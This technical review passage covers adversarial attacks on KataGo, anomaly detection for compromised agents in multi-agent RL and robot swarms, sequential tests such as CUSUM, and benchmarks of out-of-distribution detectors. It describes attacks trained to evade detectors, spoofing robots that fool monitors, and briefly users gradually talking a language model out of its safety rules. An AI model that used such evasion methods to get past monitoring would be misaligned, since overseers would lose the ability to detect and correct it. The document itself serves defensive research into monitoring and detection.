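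To check whether the pass caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games, even though the positions were as unfamiliar to the network as before, since it had received no extra training on them.

### High confidence until the capture

A new adversary soon beat the protected program in another way, by leading it to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing the group. KataGo lost 95.7% of games while using 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it plays well above the best human level. The adversary was still weak enough to lose to human amateurs.

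KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, so it gave little warning. Wang and colleagues also measured how surprising the final result was under the program's forecasts. A forecast of 99% has a surprise of 0.01 nats if the program wins and 4.6 if it loses. In games the adversary won, the average surprise was well above its level in self-play until about 40 or 50 moves from the end. This measure clearly separates the lost games from ordinary ones, but computing it requires knowing the result.

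Search also complicates the use of action probabilities. When KataGo searches, it may choose a move that its network alone gave a low probability. Scoring the chosen moves against the network's probabilities measures how far the search departs from them. The proof that the average score must be zero no longer applies, and an opponent could change the score. But the score may also differ from zero in ordinary games, so a tester would need a baseline from such games played with the same amount of search.

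Wang and colleagues compared activations more narrowly than in the robot experiment, using positions with a complete ring and nearly identical positions in which changing one stone broke the ring. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Later training on ring positions changed the same units in a similar way. This suggests that the weakness involves these units, but finding them required examples of the attack. A density model of all the activations might miss a difference confined to so few units.

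### Repairs and new adversaries up to 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that searched with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it again won nearly half its games, even when KataGo searched much more.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They trained one program through nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. They built the other on a transformer, a different type of network, because some people had blamed the weakness on KataGo's convolutional design, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board.

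| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
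| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

All these adversaries captured rings. The figures are not a fair ranking of the programs, because the adversaries received different amounts of training. But even the lowest rate is high for an opponent that plays ordinary Go badly.

The program with nine rounds of defence learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary it trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. The new adversary's rings differed from the earlier ones in size, position and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and can defend against all the versions about equally well, but the network's defence did not work reliably against new versions. A detector trained on examples of known attacks might have the same problem. A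 reference model of normal play does not need such examples, but it can also flag play that is unusual but harmless.

Another adversary, which did not use rings, beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. It induced the network to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions would stop the network from recapturing. The network's input includes the moves this rule forbids, and giving away the stones would not have helped the network even without the rule. A detector built only to recognise rings would probably miss these games.

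The transformer also lost, so the convolutional design cannot fully explain the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that always plays an opponent that judges positions the same way may never have to correct a mistake they share.

KataGo can also lose to strong ordinary play, at least when its opponent has a handicap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two extra stones and beat it by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the three-game match 2–1 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). A loss to the best human player with such a handicap is not in itself a sign of exploitation.

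KataGo has changed considerably since the May 2024 tests. According to the training project's update log, its main run got its first transformer networks in August 2026, and transformers are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. The log contains no results against adversarial opponents. Tseng and colleagues defeated a transformer, which is a reason to doubt that the new design alone removes the weakness. But theirs was a weaker program that had learned only from ordinary self-play, while KataGo's developers had been adding ring positions to its training since 2022.

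## Agents that judge other agents by their actions

A frozen policy's actions look normal under its own probabilities because the policy and the reference receive the same inputs, but an agent watching from outside has its own inputs. Suppose a defender on the goalkeeper's team has learned that the keeper dives to the side of the shot with probability 0.9. If someone tampers with the keeper's camera so that it mirrors the image, the keeper dives to the wrong side 90% of the time. The average centred score is still zero under the keeper's own policy, which is applied to the mirrored images, but it is −1.76 under the defender's model, which uses the ball's true direction.

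The defender's advantage depends on this difference in inputs. If a kicker exploits the keeper through legal moves and the defender receives all the keeper's inputs, the average under an accurate model returns to zero.

### Team-mates that predict each other

Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent in a team one prediction network per team-mate. From the agent's own observations so far, the network computes a probability p(a) for every action the team-mate might take next. The networks learned from 20,000 episodes of normal play, after the policies had stopped changing. The normality score averages over the last w steps:

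$$N_t=\frac1w\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t}\ln\frac{p_l(a_l)}{\max_a p_l(a)}.$$

An agent raises an alarm when a team-mate's score falls below a threshold.

Dividing by the largest probability corrects for how predictable the situation is, but less completely than adding the entropy does in the centred score. Each term equals the centred score's term minus (H + ln max p), which varies with the situation. A normal agent averages −0.45 when the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and −0.35 when they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It averages zero when one action is certain or all are equally likely. A single threshold is therefore stricter in some situations than in others. The score also cannot exceed zero, and an agent that always takes the most probable action scores exactly zero, so this rule never flags a program that is stuck repeating that action.

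Kazari and colleagues tested the score in two StarCraft battles with teams of five and ten, a game of tag with three hunters, and a foraging game in which five agents collect food on a small grid. They compromised one agent at a time, in two ways. In the action attack, a policy trained to minimise the team's reward chose the victim's actions. In the observation attack, which resembles the mirrored camera, false observations steered the victim towards such actions, but its own network still computed them.

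With the average taken from the start of each episode, the AUROC for the action attack was 1 in both StarCraft battles, 0.980 in tag and 0.979 in foraging. For the observation attack, it was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in tag and 0.873 in foraging. In the larger battle, which could last 150 steps, the team-mates detected both attacks within ten steps on average, with almost no false alarms. Detection took up a larger share of the 25-step episodes in tag. Agents there have only five actions, and the predictor gives all five about the same probability at the start of an episode, so every action scores about zero at first, with or without an attack.

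In the foraging task, an attack trained to avoid this detector did as much damage as the action attack but was detected only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another. Alternatively, the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour ruins the result. In that case a better predictor would be of limited help, because the harmful actions really are nearly normal.

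### A robot swarm and three alarm rules

The robots studied by Wenger and colleagues spread out to monitor an area. Every three seconds, each robot broadcasts its position and then heads for the centre of its own region, the points closer to it than to any other robot. The robots tend to move apart as a result, so an antagonist can gain control of a place by driving there, since the others will leave that place to it.

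The reference model is a normalizing flow fitted to about 37,000 motions from 350 simulated runs, all of them normal. It gives a density for each motion, based on the positions of the other robots and the borders of the area. Wenger and colleagues then tested it on five kinds of antagonist:

- The brute-force robot drives straight to its target.
- The sneaky robot behaves normally until it is close to its proper position, then creeps towards the target in small steps.
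- The Weibull robot follows the normal rule but gives extra weight to ground near the target.
- The aggressive Weibull robot does the same with stronger weights.
- The spoofing robot drives straight to the target while broadcasting the positions a normal robot would have. On arrival it broadcasts its true position, so the others receive a single strange jump.

Wenger and colleagues compared three alarm rules. The first flags a robot as soon as any motion has a density below a threshold. The second counts these rare motions and flags a robot if the count would be improbable for a normal one. The third averages the log-density of all the robot's motions so far, which gives the raw log-likelihood score, and flags the robot if the average is too low. They set the thresholds on 100 further normal runs, aiming for at most 5% false positives.

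The mean rule gave the best overall results. In 1,000 simulated runs per type, it detected at least 80% of each kind of antagonist and flagged fewer than 5% of normal robots. The any-rare-motion rule was sensitive but raised too many false alarms. The count rule did slightly better than the mean rule against antagonists that make many odd motions, but it was unsuitable for detecting spoofing because a rare motion adds only one to the count, however extreme it is. A single extremely improbable jump can lower the mean of a whole run.

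Wenger and colleagues' new network improved detection rates over their earlier one for almost every combination of rule and antagonist. They also report that it fits normal motions far better, with an average log-density of 5.77 instead of 1.96, but those two numbers are not comparable because the new network describes motions differently.

The researchers then made 206 runs with three to five real wheeled robots, without training the network on any real data. The results were similar to those in simulation, with slightly lower detection. The main exception was spoofing, which the count rule and the mean rule sometimes missed because the small test area shortened the final jump. The any-rare-motion rule caught spoofing very reliably. It also raised fewer false alarms than in simulation, because the real runs were shorter and gave each robot fewer chances to make a rare motion.

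The mean rule can also clear an antagonist that it has already flagged. Suppose a robot's first five motions each score 4 nats below the normal average, and the threshold is 1 nat below it. Fifteen normal motions then bring the mean back up to the threshold. Wenger and colleagues show an aggressive Weibull robot that escaped detection this way. The rule detected 88.3% of aggressive Weibull robots, but 96.1% of those that reached their target, so many of the robots it missed never got there. These results are more reassuring for protecting the target than for finding every compromised robot.

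### From rare actions to false alarms

Flagging a robot for any rare motion fails because each motion is another chance of a false alarm. If a normal robot has a 5% chance of a rare motion at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Over 50 steps it is 92%. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% over 20 steps, the tester would have to lower the chance per step to 0.26%, which makes small deviations much harder to catch.

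Counting rare motions is a sensible correction, but the printed rule contains a flaw. It flags a robot with k rare motions out of n if

$$\binom{n}{k}f^k(1-f)^{n-k}<\alpha,$$

where f is the chance that a normal motion is rare and α is the permitted false-positive rate. The left side is the probability of exactly k rare motions. A standard test would use the probability of k or more.

The difference is modest in short runs. With f and α both at 5%, the printed rule flags a robot with five rare motions out of 45, because the probability of exactly five is 4.9%, even though the probability of five or more is 7.3%. The rule fails in long runs. After 59 motions, it flags a robot with no rare motions. After 1,500, it flags every robot, because even the most likely count, 75, has a probability below 5%. The simulated runs ended after at most 50 steps, so these failures did not arise, but using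 the probability of the exact count may help explain why the count rule exceeded its 5% limit. Correlation between a robot's successive motions is another likely cause.

Even a rule that stays within its false-positive limit can produce mostly false alarms if antagonists are rare. In the test data, normal robots outnumbered each type of antagonist by more than 50 to one. At 50 to one, a rule that detects 80% of antagonists and wrongly flags 5% of normal robots would average 2.5 false alarms for every 0.8 correct ones, so only 24% of its alarms would be right. That share would rise to 62% if the rule wrongly flagged only 1% of normal robots and still detected 80% of antagonists, but this is optimistic because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer antagonists.

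The ratio of 50 probably comes from pooling the normal robots of all the runs, since each run had one antagonist and at most 19 normal robots. Antagonists could be much rarer in real use. With 1,000 normal robots per antagonist, under 2% of the alarms from the 5% rule would identify an antagonist.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Wenger and colleagues tried having the swarm ignore a flagged robot's position when dividing up the area. In the run they show, a normal robot then moved towards the antagonist's target, and the antagonist lost its exclusive control. If the swarm ignored a normal robot by mistake, other robots would cover the same ground, which would waste effort but do little harm, and less than shutting the robot down would.

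### Testing while the agent acts

An average over the whole log also reacts slowly to a late change. When Kazari and colleagues started their attacks at a random point in the first half of a StarCraft battle, detection became noticeably worse because the average included normal actions from before the attack. A shorter window helps, but its score is noisier, so the tester must set a lower threshold to avoid false alarms.

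Sequential tests update the evidence after each action and stop once there is enough to decide. *Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) describes two classic ones. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the log-likelihood ratio of two models and stops when the sum crosses an upper or a lower threshold. Suppose a normal agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the alternative is an agent that chooses uniformly at random. The three actions then add −0.74, +0.51 and +1.20 to the sum. On average, the sum falls by 0.30 per step if the agent is normal and rises by 0.32 if it is random.

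Wald's test assumes that the same model applies throughout. If an agent behaves normally for 900 steps and then starts acting at random, a running sum that never stopped would have fallen to about −267, and would need more than 800 further steps to climb back to zero. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the sum go below zero:

$$R_t=\max\!\left(0,\;R_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{changed}}(a_t)}{p_{\text{normal}}(a_t)}\right).$$

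With an alarm threshold of 7, CUSUM detects this change after about 22 steps. The centred score averaged over the whole log would be only 1.4 standard errors below zero even 50 steps after the change.

CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so researchers usually state its error rate as the mean time between false alarms. With a threshold of 7, that is at least e⁷, or about 1,100 steps. Doubling the threshold to 14 raises it to at least 1.2 million steps but only doubles the detection delay, to about 43 steps. An agent could still avoid detection by misbehaving in short bursts, because the sum falls during the normal steps in between. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to conversations in which a user gradually tries to talk a language model out of its safety rules, where each message is a weak and noisy signal.

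### CUSUM with continuous commands

CUSUM in this form needs a model of the changed behaviour, which a tester rarely has. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) avoids this need by testing for any lasting shift in a normality score. Its prediction networks output a bell curve over the team-mate's next command, with a mean and a covariance matrix. The score z is the log-density of the actual command minus the log-density at the peak. This equals −r²/2, where r is the command's distance from the mean in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between the command's components.

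For a command with d dimensions, normal behaviour gives z a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation. Adding d/2 therefore gives exactly the centred score, and the baseline no longer drifts as it did with discrete actions. Kazari and colleagues divide the centred score by its standard deviation to get x, and run two sums:

$$c^+_t=\max(0,\,c^+_{t-1}+x_t-w),\qquad c^-_t=\max(0,\,c^-_{t-1}-x_t-w).$$

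The sum c⁺ grows if the team-mate is too predictable, and c⁻ grows if its commands are too improbable. The slack w prevents small fluctuations from accumulating.

They tested this in four games. In Multiwalker, two-legged robots carry a package together, and in Pistonball, a row of pistons moves a ball. Tag and World Comm are pursuit games. The attacks replaced one agent's commands with those of a policy trained to harm the team, with random commands, or with slightly altered versions of the agent's own. The table gives the team's average reward, with the AUROC in brackets.

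| Game | No attack | Trained attack | Random commands | Slight alterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 (0.996) | −75.6 (0.995) | −42.7 (0.674) |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 (0.993) | 68.1 (0.843) | 90.4 (0.653) |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 (0.995) | 30.4 (0.677) | 34.7 (0.884) |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 (0.999) | 202.1 (0.997) | 215.1 (0.581) |

Kazari and colleagues conclude that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection. Their results for the trained attack support this, but other results fit the conclusion less well. In World Comm, random commands reduced the team's reward by about two thirds as much as the trained attack did, and the detector was not much better than guessing. In Multiwalker, slight alterations did about a third as much damage as the trained attack, and the detector's AUROC was only 0.674.

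CUSUM outperformed a windowed average in 16 of the 20 comparisons, some of which used attacks trained to avoid detection. The largest gain was for random commands in Multiwalker, where the AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.995. Both methods easily detected the trained attack. The gain depends on the slack w, which is difficult to choose well without examples of the attack. For the same random commands, the AUROC was 0.85 with no slack, 0.99 with a slack of 0.5 and 0.55 with a slack of 1.

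Including correlations in the bell curve also helped detection. If two joints normally move together with a correlation of 0.95, moving each by one standard deviation in opposite directions is very unusual. That command has a centred score of −19, but it would score zero under a model that treats the joints as independent. In Multiwalker, treating the dimensions as independent lowered the AUROC for random commands from 0.99 to 0.73.

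Kazari and colleagues report, as evidence that bell curves fit well enough, that the normal average of z was close to −d/2 in all four games. In Multiwalker, for example, it was −2.010 against an expected −2. This is weak evidence, because fitting by maximum likelihood adjusts the width of the curve until the average of r² equals d, whatever the true shape. Even a single bell curve fitted to the goalkeeper that always dives to −1 or +1 would pass this check. Comparing the variance of z with d/2 would be more informative.

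The method detected the most damaging attacks in fewer than five steps on average, but this average leaves out episodes in which it missed the attack. The 2023 figures include missed attacks as lasting until the end of the episode, so the two sets of times are not comparable.

In both studies, one alarm from any team-mate was enough, and the watching agents were trustworthy. A compromised watching agent could raise a false alarm about a normal team-mate, and requiring alarms from several agents would guard against that. A compromised agent can also slow detection when the agents' evidence is pooled. *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2013) proves that a single compromised sensor feeding a shared CUSUM can make the detection delay grow in proportion to the time between false alarms, instead of with its logarithm.

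### Betting against normal behaviour

A tester who reruns an ordinary fixed-length test after every action, and stops at the first significant result, will raise too many false alarms. *Betting on Equilibrium* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, which means reanalysing data until a result looks significant. The paper instead treats the test as a series of bets against normal behaviour. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by some factor after each round. If behaviour is normal, the factor's expected value is at most 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

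Likelihood ratios can serve as these factors, but Gauthier and colleagues bet on payoffs instead. They test whether players are in equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better on average by changing strategy alone. For each player and each alternative action, the factor is 1 − λX, where λ sets the size of the bet. X is the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have brought in that round. The stake grows when the alternative would have brought a higher payoff.

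Such a test can catch an exploited agent even when its actions are normal for its policy. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 20% of a new kicker's shots but would have saved 50% by standing still. If, out of every 100 shots, standing still would have saved 40 that went in and missed 10 that the keeper saved, a bet with λ = 0.3 grows by an average of 0.069 nats per shot. With three possible actions to test, the stake must reach 60 times its starting value to keep the overall error at 5%, which takes about 60 shots. The tester needs to know what each alternative would have achieved, and the basic version of the test assumes that the players draw their actions from the same distribution in every round.

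When there are many players and alternatives, Gauthier and colleagues can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. This helps within one large game but doesn't solve the problem of rare antagonists, because the share counts as zero in any game without alarms. If 999 out of 1,000 swarms contain no antagonist, a 5% limit still permits false alarms in about 50 of them.

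### An opponent outside the agent's models

All these tests compare behaviour with a model of something familiar. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent can do when its opponent is more sophisticated than any opponent it can model. The agents in the study reason about each other to a limited depth. One agent may model its opponent as following simple rules, while one that reasons more deeply models an opponent that models it in turn.

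In this version of the ultimatum game, a sender has one unit of money in each of 12 rounds and offers the receiver a share, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of three kinds of sender. One makes random offers, and the other two bargain, one insisting on keeping at least 0.1 and the other at least 0.5. Refusing low offers makes a bargaining sender raise them but has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver should accept anything a random sender offers.

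A deeper sender can simulate this reasoning and exploit it. It opens with a generous offer, which a bargaining sender would be very unlikely to make, so the receiver classifies the sender as random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting. On average the sender kept 40 to 70% more than the receiver expected. A likelihood score cannot detect this, because a random sender makes all 11 possible offers equally often. Every sequence, including 12 offers of nothing, therefore has the same likelihood and a centred score of exactly zero.

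Alon and colleagues therefore have the agent check two other things. The first is whether the pattern of actions is typical of a known type of opponent. If the actions are independent, the share of each must lie within a fraction δ of its expected probability. If they depend on earlier rounds, the agent simulates many sequences from each known type and compresses them with gzip, an ordinary file compressor. The observed sequence must compress about as well as the simulated ones, so a sender that keeps repeating an offer fails because its sequence compresses too well. The second is whether the agent's total reward falls within the range it would expect against that type. A type that fails either check stays ruled out. Once no type is left, the agent abandons its models and switches to a defensive policy.

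In the ultimatum game, that policy refuses every further offer, which hurts both players. In response to the threat, the sender varied its offers and kept the receiver's total within the permitted range until doing so no longer benefited it. The ratio of the sender's total reward to the receiver's fell by more than 40%.

With strict settings, the receiver often flagged senders that really were random and then refused offers it should have accepted. Twelve rounds are very few for judging randomness. With 11 possible offers, at least one must occur twice in 12 rounds, so no sequence of 12 can pass the frequency check unless δ is at least 0.83. Alon and colleagues therefore let δ depend on the round. The settings that worked best against one kind of sender were not the best against the others.

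The second game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The row player knows which of two payoff tables applies, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's choices. Both learn their payoffs only at the end, so the reward check cannot help. In one table, the top row gives the row player 4, 0 and 2 across the three columns, and the bottom row gives 4, 0 and −2. The row player can choose the bottom row to suggest that the other table applies, where the column player would lose nothing by picking the first column. A column player that believes this picks the first column and loses 4.

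A still deeper column player recognises the bluff, picks the third column and gains 2 per round. With the typicality check, the row player detected that these choices did not fit the simpler opponent it had assumed. It switched to the top row, which has the best worst case. The column player's best reply was the middle column, which gave both players zero. The row player could have secured at least zero by always choosing the top row, but the check let it try the more profitable bluff first and stop when the opponent did not match its model.

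## Scoring actions compared with scoring states and transitions

Besides the agent's actions, a log records the situations the agent got into (states) and what happened after each action (transitions). A tester can fit a probability model to either. When an opponent exploits a frozen agent through legal moves, all the evidence is in the states and transitions, because the agent's policy is unchanged and its terms cancel in the ratio of the trajectory probabilities with and without the exploit. Most detectors benchmarked for reinforcement learning score states or transitions.

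### Three scores and the faults they miss

The action score is ln q(a | s), as before. The occupancy score is ln ρ(s, a), where ρ is the density of the state-action pairs that the agent visits in normal play. The transition score, ln q(s′ | s, a), measures how expected the next state s′ was, given the current state and action.

Suppose one in 10,000 shots at the goalkeeper robot is a chip and the rest are low. The robot always jumps for a chip, and it stands still for one low shot in a thousand. If somebody overrides the robot so that it stands still for a low shot, the action has a surprise of 6.9 nats. But the pair "low shot, stand still" has an occupancy of about 0.001, ten times that of "chip, jump", so an occupancy threshold that flagged the override would also flag every chip. The transition score is normal too, because the ball and the robot's body still move according to physics.

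If the kicker lies motionless beside the ball, the keeper faces a situation that its recordings don't contain, so the occupancy is very low. The keeper still draws its actions from its own policy, so its centred action score averages zero. The transition score may also look normal, because a motionless body is easy to predict.

A transition score can detect a worn motor that shortens every dive by a fifth, because the fault changes only how the keeper moves in response to its commands. Those commands still suit the positions it is in, and it has been in all those positions before.

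Most real faults don't separate the scores as neatly as these examples do. Since ln ρ(s, a) = ln ρ(s) + ln q(a | s), the occupancy score includes the action score and misses a strange action only when variation in ln ρ(s) between situations is large enough to hide it. A fitted transition model also tends to predict badly in situations missing from its training data, so its score often changes when only the situation is new.

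### PEDM: predicting the next state

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), a transition detector that later studies treat as the standard method for comparison. Five networks each receive the state and the action and output a bell curve for every number in the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and computes the mean squared error between each of the 1,000 samples and the actual next state. The smallest error is the anomaly score, because one good prediction is enough to call a transition normal.

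Haider and colleagues also tried replacing this score with a likelihood, the density that the networks assign to the observed next state. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole and the state has five numbers, the density did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.96 for the original score. On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose state has 23 numbers, it reached 0.84 against 0.93. They explain that in many dimensions even normal states have very low densities, and tiny prediction errors can dominate the estimate. Overconfidence probably also contributes. If a network predicts one joint with a standard deviation of 0.01 and misses by 0.03, the log-density drops by 4.5 nats, while the squared error barely changes.

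Their severe faults changed body masses or commands by up to 100%, or pushed the robot with a constant force. On CartPole, scoring transitions worked better than scoring states alone. The policy countered the faults so well that it lost only 2% of its reward and kept the pole in familiar positions. A bell curve fitted to the states alone had an AUROC of 0.39, while PEDM had 0.96. On HalfCheetah, where the faults reduced the reward by 15%, a nearest-neighbour search on triples of state, action and next state did as well as PEDM, at 0.93.

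### DEXTER: patterns over several steps

PEDM scores one step at a time, so it can miss errors that are small at each step but related over time, such as those from a smudge on a camera lens. Nasvytis and colleagues designed DEXTER to detect such errors. It treats each number in the state as a separate time series over the last ten steps and computes hundreds of statistics for each series, such as the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest, which is a set of random decision trees that repeatedly split the data, then scores each series by its statistics. A point that ends up alone after few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER averages the scores over all the numbers in the state. A variant, DEXTER+C, feeds this average into a CUSUM.

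To test the idea, Nasvytis and colleagues trained policies in permanent random noise. At a random moment in each test episode, the noise became correlated with its own earlier values, without growing in magnitude. On a series of pure noise, DEXTER had an AUROC of 0.89 when each value depended on the previous one and 0.83 when it depended on the one before that. PEDM's scores were 0.51 and 0.50, about chance level. DEXTER also did better in 17 of 18 comparisons with noisy sensors, in which PEDM averaged 0.59.

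Computing so many statistics takes a long time. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) keeps the isolation forests but uses only two statistics per window, the mean and the similarity of the latest value to the others. It reports about 600 times less computation and an average accuracy gain of 5 percentage points over strong competing methods, and concludes that many kinds of fault leave traces in the same few simple statistics. But a window's mean also follows any normal trend during an episode, which would raise a detector's score on a badly designed test.

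### A guarantee and its price

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, set out to guarantee a detection rate. They train five conditional autoencoders, networks that compress the next state into a few numbers and rebuild it with the help of the previous state. The rebuilding errors are small for transitions that were common in training. The researchers record the errors on clean calibration runs, choose a fraction δ between 0 and 1, and set the threshold at the error that is larger than that fraction of the recorded errors. The detector flags a transition only if all five networks' errors reach this threshold. Setting a threshold by rank in clean data comes from conformal prediction.

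Prashant and colleagues state that the method guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ, and they acknowledge that a high guaranteed rate brings many false alarms. With δ = 0.05, the threshold lies below 95% of the clean errors, so each network flags 95% of normal transitions. It also flags at least 95% of the transitions from a fault whose errors are at least as large as the clean ones. Requiring all five networks to agree lowers both rates. If their errors were independent, both would fall to 0.95⁵, or 77%. The detection rate depends on the fault, so a threshold set on clean data can fix the false-positive rate but can't guarantee detection of a fault that the networks happen to reconstruct well.

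The method can still detect faults well without the guarantee. Prashant and colleagues tested it by changing gravity, masses and lengths, as Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro had done, or by disturbing the actions. Across four environments, its AUROC for these faults was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER.

### Comparing an episode with its clean twin

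Haider and colleagues started each fault at a random moment in an episode and labelled the steps before it normal and the steps after it abnormal. Nasvytis and colleagues did the same. This design assumes that scores have no trend during a fault-free episode, but Haider and colleagues' results had already shown that they can. With faults too weak to affect the reward, the bell curve fitted to CartPole's states had an AUROC of 0.27, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The cart moves quickly into a stable position and stays there, so its first few states are the rarest in the episode, yet they all count as normal.

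In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues measured this score drift on the simulated lunar lander. They took clean episodes of up to 500 steps and labelled everything from step 166 onwards abnormal, although nothing had gone wrong. Without drift, every detector would score 0.5. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart, scored 0.81. PEDM and four others scored between 0.64 and 0.68. A density model of the states scored 0.38 because its scores drifted in the opposite direction.

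Matched-time evaluation removes this effect. It pairs every faulty episode with a clean twin run with the same random seed, then compares their scores over the same steps after the fault begins, so both sides contain the same amount of drift. With this change, the Lyapunov detector's average over nine kinds of fault fell from 0.90 to 0.54, and PEDM's fell from 0.935 to 0.874.

The twin is compared at the same time step but may be at a different stage of the task. If a stuck engine keeps the lander in the air at step 300, when its twin has already landed, any score that distinguishes flying from standing will separate the two. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences because they result from the fault. But a high figure for a stuck engine does not show that the detector picked up anything about the engine.

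### What happens to the older figures

An AUROC from a comparison within episodes may be too high or too low, depending on how the detector's clean score drifts in that environment. On CartPole, the drift lowered the density methods' AUROCs, so it probably exaggerated PEDM's lead over them. On the lunar lander, it inflated PEDM's AUROC.

Measuring how good the older detectors were requires new runs with clean twins, because simple subtraction does not reliably correct the old numbers. As a diagnostic, Mittag and colleagues suggest subtracting the AUROC measured on clean episodes from the old AUROC and adding 0.5. This gives 0.59 for the Lyapunov detector, close to the matched-time value of 0.54, but about 0.76 for PEDM, well below the matched-time value of 0.87.

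DEXTER's results on physical faults deserve particular suspicion because it usually detected minor faults better than severe ones. Nasvytis and colleagues also tested it on such faults in CartPole and in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. With minor faults, most of them changes of 1%, its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 for all ten combinations of fault and task. With severe faults, it was lower in nine of the ten, and as low as 0.55. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute the pattern to DEXTER's need for a longer stretch of data, which could explain poor results on severe faults but not good ones on faults that hardly change anything. Drift in DEXTER's scores would produce a similar AUROC for every weak fault. A later test on clean episodes is some evidence against this explanation, since it found no significant drift, but it used other environments. The same check would be easy to run on CartPole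 and Reacher.

The results of Prashant and colleagues do not have this problem, because the faults they tested lasted the whole episode and they counted false alarms in separate clean episodes.

### Fifteen detectors in six environments

Mittag and colleagues report the later test in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. They compared fifteen detectors in six environments: a lunar lander, a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), three simulated walking or running robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), and a small version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten policies per environment and refitted every detector for each policy. Their statistics treated each policy as one observation because episodes from the same policy are not independent.

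They also chose the strength of each fault without looking at any detector's results. Nine kinds of fault in six environments make 54 combinations, and the researchers could control the fault's effects well enough in 39 of them. The main comparison uses only the four faults that met this standard in all six environments: noisy readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift of all readings and a stuck actuator.

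The new method, ACTI, uses two networks. The forward network predicts how the state will change after an action, and the reverse network predicts the step back from the new state to the old one. Treating their errors as bell curves gives a likelihood in each direction, and ACTI takes the difference:

$$i_t=\ln q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\ln q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

The idea comes from the physics of time reversal. If a transition is simply hard to predict, both likelihoods should be low, so the difficulty should cancel and leave only what is abnormal.

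| Detector | What it scores | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Transitions, with actions | 0.958 |
| ACTI without actions | Transitions | 0.949 |
| PEDM | Transitions, with actions | 0.917 |
| DEXTER | States over ten steps | 0.905 |
| Occupancy | Pairs of state and action | 0.862 |
| Density model | States | 0.715 |
| Lyapunov detector | Divergence of trajectories | 0.630 |

ACTI's lead was largest on the weakest faults, where it scored 0.923 against 0.827 for PEDM. On the strongest faults, the leading transition detectors scored within 0.01 to 0.02 of each other. Adding the occupancy score to ACTI brought no improvement on any of the four faults, but it could still help in cases unlike them, such as the motionless kicker, where every step is predictable and only the situation is new.

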